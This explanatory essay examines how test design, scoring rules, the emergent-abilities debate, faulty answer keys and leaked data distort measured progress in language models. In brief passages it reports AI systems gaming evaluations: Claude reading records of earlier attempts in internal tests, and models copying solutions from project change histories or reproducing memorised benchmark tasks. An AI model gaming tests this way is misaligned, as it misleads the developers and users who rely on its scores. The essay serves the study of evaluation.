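# How the choice of evaluation shapes perceived progress in language models

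## What a capability test consists of

A language model is a computer program that responds to text with text. Developers release new models every few months, and buyers, researchers and governments want to know how much more each one can do than the one before. They usually compare models by running them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores now inform purchases, forecasts and safety policy.

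A new model can score much higher than its predecessor on one benchmark and barely higher on another. Part of that difference is real, since models improve faster at some things than at others, and part comes from how people built and ran the tests.

In most early benchmarks, the tester gave a model a question and marked its answer. Two newer kinds of system have made testing more complicated. A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it answers, and the tester can usually control how much it writes. An agent also takes actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt to them. It describes a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, the code around the model that writes its prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of the work so far. An agent's score therefore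 measures the model and the harness together.

### The choices behind a score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), treats a test as a series of decisions: which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model, how to score its responses and how to combine the scores. Choosing the scale for comparing the combined scores is another decision.

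**Tasks.** Benchmark builders tend to choose tasks that a computer can mark. Programming suits them because, as the computer scientist Lydia Chilton explains in Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?*, one can run the code and see whether it did the right thing. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that a task precise enough for automatic marking is also precise enough for developers to train on. The mix of tasks matters too. FrontierMath contains 300 hard mathematics problems, so a jump of 20 points means 60 more solved. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a model might make the same jump by getting better at mathematics generally or by picking up one skill that 60 similar problems need.

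In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a few given answers. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of 198 difficult science questions, offers four options each. Marking is trivial, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that random guessing averages 25% on four-option tests, and few people give a chatbot options to choose from in ordinary use. In a free-answer test, the model writes its own reply, so the marker must decide whether an unexpected wording is correct. Both formats are usually single-turn, meaning that the whole task arrives in one message. A multi-turn test spreads the task over a conversation. In tau-bench, for example, a second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the model under test handles the request as it unfolds. Agent tests add tools and a working environment. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent real bug reports from popular Python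 projects, and a fix passes only if it makes the failing checks succeed without breaking any others.

**Model and settings.** A model's name on a chart stands for a particular version, run with a particular prompt, amount of reasoning, degree of randomness and set of tools, on a particular company's servers. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for choosing these settings to draw out what the model can do. The effect of these settings varies by test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that different prompts and randomness settings gave one model average scores between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond. That spread was not statistically significant, because with only 198 questions a single score in that range has a standard error of about three points. The harness made a much bigger difference on SWE-bench Verified. Switching it moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that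 of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%, which are gaps easily mistaken for a new generation of model.

**Scoring rule.** Some graders look for an exact string or number, some run the model's code, and some pass the answer to a second language model or a human expert. Strict rules are cheap to apply and repeatable, but they can reject good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in the company's own testing, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because the model was unchanged, the 53-point gain came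 from the repairs and the harness change together.

Models give different answers on different runs, so testers often make several attempts at each task and must decide how to combine the results. A model that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding every time. Testers could report either figure as its score. They must also decide how to average over tasks. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares a plain mean over all tasks with a mean that first averages within each category, so that a category with many tasks does not outweigh the others. Suppose a suite has eight reading tasks and two translation tasks, and a new model gains 20 points on translation and nothing on reading. The plain mean rises by 4 points and the category mean by 10.

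### Capability and measured performance

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, while a score records what it did on certain tasks in one test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes this as the difference between competence and performance, and concludes that failing a test does not prove the model lacks the ability. The model may have misread an ambiguous instruction or reached its output limit before it finished. Success also needs interpreting, because the model may have worked out a correct answer or recalled it from its training data.

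Much everyday discussion of benchmarks doesn't specify the capability being tested. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without saying what the capability is, which leaves it unclear what a higher score means and which abilities have improved. This problem is most serious for broad claims. A higher score on SWE-bench Verified is fair evidence that a model is better at fixing faults in Python projects, at least by the standard of the projects' own tests, but much weaker evidence that it "reasons better". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) recommends looking past raw scores to the underlying factors that make systems score differently, but acknowledges that this is harder because evaluators must know what each task demands and how those demands affect success.

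The phrase "suitable conditions" also leaves open how much money, how many attempts and how much human help a model should get. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, after two errors, one of which a person had to fix. This is good evidence of what an agent can do with generous support, but poor evidence of how often it would succeed for an ordinary user, and nobody could afford to run hundreds of tasks that way. Someone planning for the near future may care more about the best case, while someone buying a product today may care more about the typical one.

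### Two ways to get progress wrong

Because performance and capability can differ, a comparison of two models can mislead in two ways. The test may fail to show that the newer model is more capable, or the score may rise without a matching rise in capability.

A grader can hide progress by marking correct answers wrong. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a conference talk in which the speaker, Heiner, described an office task whose grader accepted a phone number in only one format, which the prompt did not specify. Haiku and Fable, two Anthropic models of very different strength, both scored 20%, although by Heiner's account Fable did the task correctly 80% of the time. The choice of tasks can also hide progress. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5, because Qodo's tests had the model write code in one go and the gains were in longer, more complex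 work. Qodo built a new test with an agent and then saw the improvement. Saturation also hides progress, because a benchmark no longer separates the best models once they all score very high.

Mundane problems can also make progress look greater than it is. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier attempts. Developers may train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test, which raises its score more than its performance on other work. The International Network warns against adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions used for the final result, and ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The resulting settings fit those questions but may do little for new ones.

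Inaccurate scores can still give an accurate picture of progress. If a leak in the test environment adds ten points to both last year's model's score and this year's, both scores are too high but the gap between them is correct. A fault distorts the picture if it affects the two models differently, and so does a change in the test between measurements, such as a better harness for the newer model. The distortion can even reverse the models' ranking. The evaluation group METR found that the instructions for several of its tasks set a score for agents to reach, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

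### Three readings of one rise

Even when the tasks are sound, the grader is fair and the settings are the same for both models, the size of an improvement can be unclear. For example, one model might succeed on 90% of tasks and its successor on 95%.

In percentage points it is 5. Counted in failures it is a halving, since 10 failures in every 100 tasks have become 5. A third reading uses the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and at 95% they are 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is

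log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the chance of success. It goes from 2.20 to 2.94, a gain of about 0.75. The three readings diverge further when the same five points fall elsewhere on the range:

| Change in score | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

Percentage points suit a user who counts finished work. Someone who sends a model 1,000 equally valuable requests gets 50 more good results in each of the three rows, regardless of the model's starting score. Percentage points are also the easiest measure to check against the raw data.

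The share of errors removed is a more relevant measure for anyone who has to find and repair the failures. At a 90% success rate, a person must step in once in every ten tasks, and at 95% once in twenty, so the same staff could supervise twice as much work. But the measure is a bad guide to early progress, because a model that goes from 5% to 10% has doubled its successes while removing only about a twentieth of its errors.

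Log-odds are symmetric around 50% and do not flatten as scores approach 0% or 100%, so they are useful for comparing gains from different starting points. On this scale, a move from 90% to 95% equals a move from 50% to about 68%. The comparison makes most sense if an improvement in a model multiplies its odds of success by roughly the same factor on every task, here a little over two. This assumption can fail. An average of 90% might come from a model that succeeds nine times in ten on every task, or from one that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. In the second case, no single task has log-odds of 2.20, the value that corresponds to 90%.

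Flaws in a test affect some measures of progress more than others. Suppose a model scores 90% and its successor 95%. The gain is 5 points, the log-odds gain is 0.75, and half the errors are gone. If 4% of the questions have wrong answers in the key, a perfect model would score 96%. The successor has then removed five of the six points of error that any model could remove, or 83%, but the gain is still 5 points. Correcting for guessing has a different effect. If each question has four options, rescaling the scores so that guessing counts as zero increases the gain to 6.7 points and the log-odds gain to 0.77, while the share of errors removed stays at exactly half.

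*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) shows how much the choice of scale can matter. It compares a large accuracy gap on a benchmark's easy tier, from 17% to 62%, with a much smaller one on real data, from 57% to 66%, and calculates what share of the benchmark gap did not carry over. That share is 78.5% in points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% as error reduction. It is more than half on all three scales, so it is safe to conclude that most of the gap did not carry over. The claim that four-fifths was lost depends on the scale as well as the data.

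None of the three measures gives the true size of an improvement, because the scores don't define a unit of capability. Percentage points count every extra success equally, error reduction gives a success more weight when fewer failures remain, and log-odds assume a model of how ability affects the chance of success. Whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down can therefore depend on the measure. If a model scores 50%, then 75%, then 87.5% in successive years, it gains 25 points and then 12.5, which looks like a slowdown, but it also halves its error rate each year, which looks steady.

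## All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Many tasks have several parts, and the scoring rule determines how much credit a partly correct answer gets. An all-or-nothing rule gives credit only when every part is right. A common example is exact match, which requires the model's answer to be identical to the expected one. A graded rule gives partial credit, for example in proportion to the number of parts that are right.

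Suppose a task has n parts and a model gets each one right with probability p. If success on one part has no bearing on the others, the chance of getting two parts right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and the chance of getting the whole task right is

score = pⁿ.

The average partial-credit score is simply p. The two rules give very different pictures of a model that improves in equal steps:

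| Each part right (the partial-credit score) | All 5 parts right | All 20 parts right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |

Suppose a question has five independent parts, a model gets each one right with probability p, and it earns credit only if all five are right. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds about 5 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 26. With twenty parts, the score barely changes until that last step. Converting the scores to log-odds does not remove the effect. As p goes from 50% to 90%, the log-odds of getting one part right rise by 2.20, and the log-odds of getting all five right rise by 3.80.

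The formula is only approximate because errors are rarely independent. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 217 tasks and checked whether they followed all their instructions, using a checklist that averaged 33 items per task. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 86% of the checks and had a perfect checklist on 28% of the tasks. If the 33 checks were independent, the formula would give less than 1%. Failures evidently cluster in certain tasks, and 28% is about what eight independent checks would give. The all-or-nothing rule still magnifies differences between models. Across the eight models tested, the share of checks passed ranged only from 80% to 86%, while the share of tasks with a perfect checklist ranged from 10% to 28%.

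Multiple-choice marking can create jumps in a different way. The model gives each option a probability, and the marker typically counts the most probable option as its answer. If the right option has 32% and a wrong one has 35%, the model scores zero, but it gets full marks if the right option rises to 36%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a smoothly changing quantity crosses a threshold and the score goes from 0 to 1. When many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, the benchmark score jumps.

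### The 2022 claim of emergent abilities

These effects became central to a dispute about what happens as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from smaller models would not predict it. They measured size by the amount of computation used in training and by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

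Arithmetic was a leading example of an ability that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues found dozens of similar cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Such reports worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

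Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could make gradual improvement look like emergence. When they rescored six BIG-Bench tasks using cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer, the loss improved even among small models whose ordinary scores were flat. But they thought the scoring rule did not fully explain emergence, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which have no partly correct answers, and on three tasks that they rescored with partial credit.

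### The case that scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule probably explained the published cases. Their mathematical model starts from the finding that loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters, they suppose that the loss per token (a word or a piece of one) is

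loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, so that probability is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. An answer of L tokens is then entirely correct with probability of about p^L, which stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply. The alternative they propose is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. It is roughly L(1 − p), a straight line in p, so it improves as smoothly as p does.

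They tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually, so the difference in shape came entirely from the scoring. However, four sizes are few for judging the shape of a curve, especially with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

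A small test can exaggerate a jump further. Suppose a model gets each of five digits right 25% of the time. Its exact-match rate is about 0.1%, so on 100 questions it will most likely score zero and look no better than a model that can't do arithmetic. On 10,000 questions it should get about ten right. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 model performed above chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

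For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. If emergence depended only on the model and the task, they reasoned, it should appear under every reasonable scoring rule. In a set of BIG-Bench results that Wei had labelled by hand, emergence appeared under only 4 of the 39 measures, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two measures. In a more direct test, they took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The jumps disappeared.

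Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. In one family of networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but they don't show that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

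The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. The paper acknowledges that token errors are not independent and states that language models may still have emergent abilities. A Stanford HAI news article about the work, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), went further, quoting Schaeffer as saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That claim does not follow from the experiments, which showed smooth curves after the fact and did not forecast when a larger model would pass a given test.

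### Wei's replies

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepted that some jumps become smooth under another measure but denied that this makes them unimportant. For many tasks, people want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and Wei saw little use in giving partial credit for 37. Any rule for giving it would also be arbitrary. For example, 999 is only one away from 1,000, but a rule that compares digits would give it no credit.

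Wei's second reply was that a smooth measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it to forecast exact-match scores, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Even if tests of many more model sizes showed a steep rise instead of a sudden jump, researchers still couldn't tell from the small models' flat scores when the rise would begin. This is a good answer to the claim that emergence is an illusion, but it changes the subject somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues were mainly asking whether the model's behaviour changes abruptly, while Wei was asking whether anyone can predict a useful ability before it appears.

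Wei also disputed that smooth measures always remove the jump. In transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the cross-entropy loss had a sharp bend, and several partial-credit measures rose at the same model size as the original score. On other tasks, performance fell as models grew and then suddenly rose, and Wei doubted that any other measure would make that pattern look smooth.

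Wei's later post, *Some intuitions about large language models*, points to a weakness in the mathematical model. The evidence for smooth loss comes mostly from averages over huge amounts of varied text, and Wei describes that average as a mixture of many tasks. As it falls, mathematics may improve a great deal while grammar has already stopped improving. The average can therefore fall smoothly even if one task improves suddenly, so researchers have to measure whether p rises smoothly on a particular task.

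### Jumps under smooth measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models during training, using MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart. Accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell to about 2.2. Two smooth measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, showed the same turning point. Performance climbed gradually after that.

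Du and colleagues also challenged the LaMDA result. On four-option questions whose answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, which is much better, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. A Brier score can therefore fall just because a model has become less overconfident. Assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, Du and colleagues calculated the guessing level for the four LaMDA tasks and found that only the largest model beat it. If that assumption is right, the smooth curves showed little real progress before the largest model.

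Partial credit smooths the curve on some tasks but not others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with a version of the Brier score that considers only the probability of the right option. Performance on questions in Persian became smooth, but MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. When they grouped questions by difficulty, they found that averaging had hidden two opposite trends in the flat stretch before the rise, even with a smooth score. On hard questions, models got worse with size before they got better, while on easy ones they improved, declined and improved again. One hard MMLU question asks which way heat "doesn't flow", and the smaller models tended to answer as if the "doesn't" were missing.

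Chance in training is another source of jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 models of each size, which differed only in random factors such as their starting values. At many sizes the models split into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. No model below a minimum size succeeded, but above it the share of successful models grew fairly gradually. Developers usually train one model of each size, so a chart of their results can jump because one model happened to fail and the model of the next larger size happened to succeed.

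The same researchers reset the final layers of a small Qwen language model 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, the retrained models fell into two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models had not relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. The split was real and also appeared in the loss, but it had more to do with the answer format than with knowledge of MMLU's 57 subjects.

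*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of sudden internal change. It examines Pythia, a family of small open models with copies saved throughout training. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then leapt between one saved copy and the next. The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Transplanting the later copy's patterns into 16 attention components of the earlier copy produced most of the missing performance. This shows a cause inside the model that a scoring rule cannot explain. However, the largest model studied had only 410 million parameters, and the leaps happened during training, not between finished models of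 different sizes.

Scores on broad benchmarks may still rise smoothly, because these benchmarks combine many skills that models acquire at different points. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of two sets of public leaderboard results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

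A jump on a chart is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The evidence is stronger if the jump also appears with a smooth scoring rule, on a larger test and in repeated training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* also suggests varying the prompt and the subset of questions, and checking the model's internal mechanism.

### Thresholds in usefulness

A model that improves smoothly can still become useful abruptly. Suppose a five-part task takes a person an hour, checking the model's attempt takes 12 minutes, and a failed attempt is worthless. Using the model saves time only if it succeeds at the whole task more than 20% of the time, which requires p, its success rate on each part, to exceed about 72%. At p = 50%, the person spends an average of 70 minutes per task, which is longer than working without the model. At p = 90%, the average is 37 minutes. A partial-credit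 score would rise steadily throughout and would not show when the model became worth using.

Partial credit is the better guide to a model's value when a person can keep the correct parts of an answer and quickly fix the rest. A model that gets four parts out of five right then saves most of the work. The appropriate scoring rule depends on whether an imperfect answer can still be used. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, while a list of 50 companies with one wrong address is still useful.

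Some newer benchmarks report both all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores. *WideSearch* (2025) asks agents to gather facts from the web into a table, and counts a task as a success only if the whole table is correct. It also scores individual rows and items, because the all-or-nothing rule is often too coarse for detailed analysis. On *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean version, GPT-5.5 got fewer than a fifth of the tables completely right but scored 53.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missing or incorrect rows.

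The two rules can rank models differently. On the Korean test, Solar-Open-2-preview completed 9.7% of tables perfectly and GPT-5.4-mini 5.7%, but GPT-5.4-mini had the higher row score, 33.3 against 24.4. Solar got a few short tables entirely right and did badly on the rest. *Ko-WideSearch* therefore uses the share of perfect tables as its headline result and row scores to rank the systems.

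## Tests that are too easy, too hard, mislabelled or leaked

Under any scoring rule, a test can only separate two models on questions that at least one of them sometimes gets wrong and at least one sometimes gets right. Suppose a new model has nine times its predecessor's odds of success on every question, and both models take three sets of questions:

| Question set | Older model | Newer model | Points gained |
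|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.0% | 99.8% | 1.8 |
| Medium | 25.0% | 75.0% | 50.0 |
| Hard | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 |

The improvement is the same in every row, but progress would seem to have stalled on the easy set and to have made a breakthrough on the medium set, while both models would seem incapable on the hard set. If each set has 100 questions, the expected difference between the models is less than two questions on the easy set and less than two on the hard set, so they could easily tie on either.

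For the same reason, scores on a fixed test tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time. If a model starts at 0.2% and the odds of success triple every year, the score takes three years to reach 5%, four more to reach 81% and another three to reach 99%. Ability, measured in log-odds, grows at a constant rate throughout, but the score barely moves at first, then rises quickly, then levels off. On a test with a wide mix of difficulties, the score rises more gradually and over a longer period, because at every stage some questions are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

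MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, went from too hard to too easy, as shown by the scores in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% two years later, and AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results. Models were still improving on harder tests. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

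### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answers in a test's answer key lower the score that a perfect model would get. They can also hide an improvement almost completely if they are common mistakes that weaker models make too. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, and a new model gets 99% of the correctly labelled questions right, up from 94% for its predecessor. If the older model matches the key on 80% of the mislabelled questions and the newer one on none, the score rises only from 93.3% to about 94%.

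Errors on this scale are common. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions had errors. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions did. One virology answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola, and an econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that it didn't include.

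Gema and colleagues also found that removing faulty questions changed the rankings. In virology, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first, but this jump reflects small differences in score. Before the removal, the top 16 places were only three points apart. Afterwards, just 43 questions remained, and one question separated joint first place from joint fifth.

Lee argues that a model cannot score much above 93% on MMLU without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The limit is probably less strict than that, because a model can match a wrong answer key by luck, and an ambiguous question may still have one answer that most readers would choose.

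In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence for a soft ceiling. They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones to produce what they call "platinum" benchmarks. A sample of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple mathematics word problems, contained 30 faulty questions. The models made an average of 18.8 errors before the cleaning and 4.3 afterwards. About three-quarters of the apparent errors therefore came from faulty questions, but the average model lost only about 15 of the 30 marks available on those questions.

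Faults in the benchmark accounted for about half of the models' errors on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, but only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions. The models' real errors on GSM8K matter because developers had begun to treat it as finished once models scored about 95%. On the cleaned version, OpenAI's o1 made 2 errors in 274 questions and Mistral Small made 19, so the benchmark could still distinguish between models. The cleaning also revealed that three of the models, when asked which of two events happened second, gave the first event more than 85% of the time.

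*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check tasks from 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. These problems included ambiguous instructions and software conflicts as well as wrong answers, so a perfect model would not necessarily lose a quarter of the marks.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) looked for suspicious questions with a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land traced some of the errors to older datasets that benchmark builders had reused.

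### Hidden requirements in coding tests

Coding benchmarks have a similar problem when their automatic checks require something the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to avoid this. The company had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. By early 2026, however, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

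OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working fix with a differently named function would fail. In another, the description covered only one of the three bugs tested.

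The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. Score gains would then have slowed however fast coding ability was improving. The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which o3 had struggled with.

It is less clear how much such faults distort comparisons between models. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. Parts of the work whose checks depended on an unstated name failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for similar parts whose checks did not. Removing the affected checks left the ranking of models largely unchanged. But *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query tasks in which corrections changed the rankings.

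### Leaked answers

Ding also found that tests requiring unstated names favour agents that reproduce the names used in the original project. A model might guess the right name, or it might have memorised it from its training data. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks, worth six points, that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A faulty check can therefore hide progress by a model that solves the task from scratch and exaggerate progress by one that has memorised the solution.

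To see how widespread the leak was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development, and stopped reporting scores on the test. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks but not how many points this added to their scores.

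A controlled comparison would give an older and a newer model the same two tests, one public and one fresh, of equal difficulty. Suppose the older model scores 60% on the public test and 58% on the fresh one, while the newer model scores 80% and 68%. The gain is 20 points on the public test but only 10 on the fresh one, so half of the apparent gain did not carry over. Testing only the newer model would not be enough, since the older one may also have benefited from leaks.

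Good comparisons of this kind are scarce. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the questions most and least similar to training data. Leaks may not explain all of that gap, because common programming problems are both easier and more likely to appear in training data. LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, records when each problem appeared, so testers can select problems newer than a model's training data, but they still have to check that the new problems are as hard as the old ones.

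In February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of leakage. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

A model that scores 80.3% on a test with 30% broken tasks must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the test. Some broken tasks had checks so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, and the model may have passed others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past code changes. The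 57-point rise therefore can't be read as a measure of coding progress alone.

As of November 2026, OpenAI recommended neither benchmark, but Ganhotra notes that developers had continued to advertise scores on them. In its announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions evidence of memorisation in a note beside the SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar footnote. OpenAI has not published which individual tasks it judged broken, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores without them. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

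Keeping a test private prevents some leaks but can make its scores hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for its predecessor, but did not say what the tasks were, so nobody outside the company can tell what the improvement means. A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the answers, by training it on similar tasks or by releasing whichever version scores best.

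### The complaint that higher scores brought no extra usefulness

In early 2025, some people who built products on language models complained that benchmark scores were rising but the models were not becoming more useful. The founder of a start-up that used models to find security flaws in large programs said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had brought a big improvement in 2024, but that later releases, including OpenAI's reasoning models, had brought almost none. Founders in other industries reported the same.

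The founder suspected that some developers had trained on the answers, but thought the form of the tests mattered too. Most benchmarks consisted of short, self-contained puzzles, while the start-up's work required navigating a large program and understanding what it was supposed to protect. The models also kept reporting doubtful flaws after being told to report only serious ones.

Leaks were probably not the whole explanation, because newer models also did better on some private question sets. The form of the tests is a more convincing reason. A start-up's own tests can have the same weakness. For example, the code-review company Qodo missed the gains in Claude Opus 4.5 until it built a test that used an agent.

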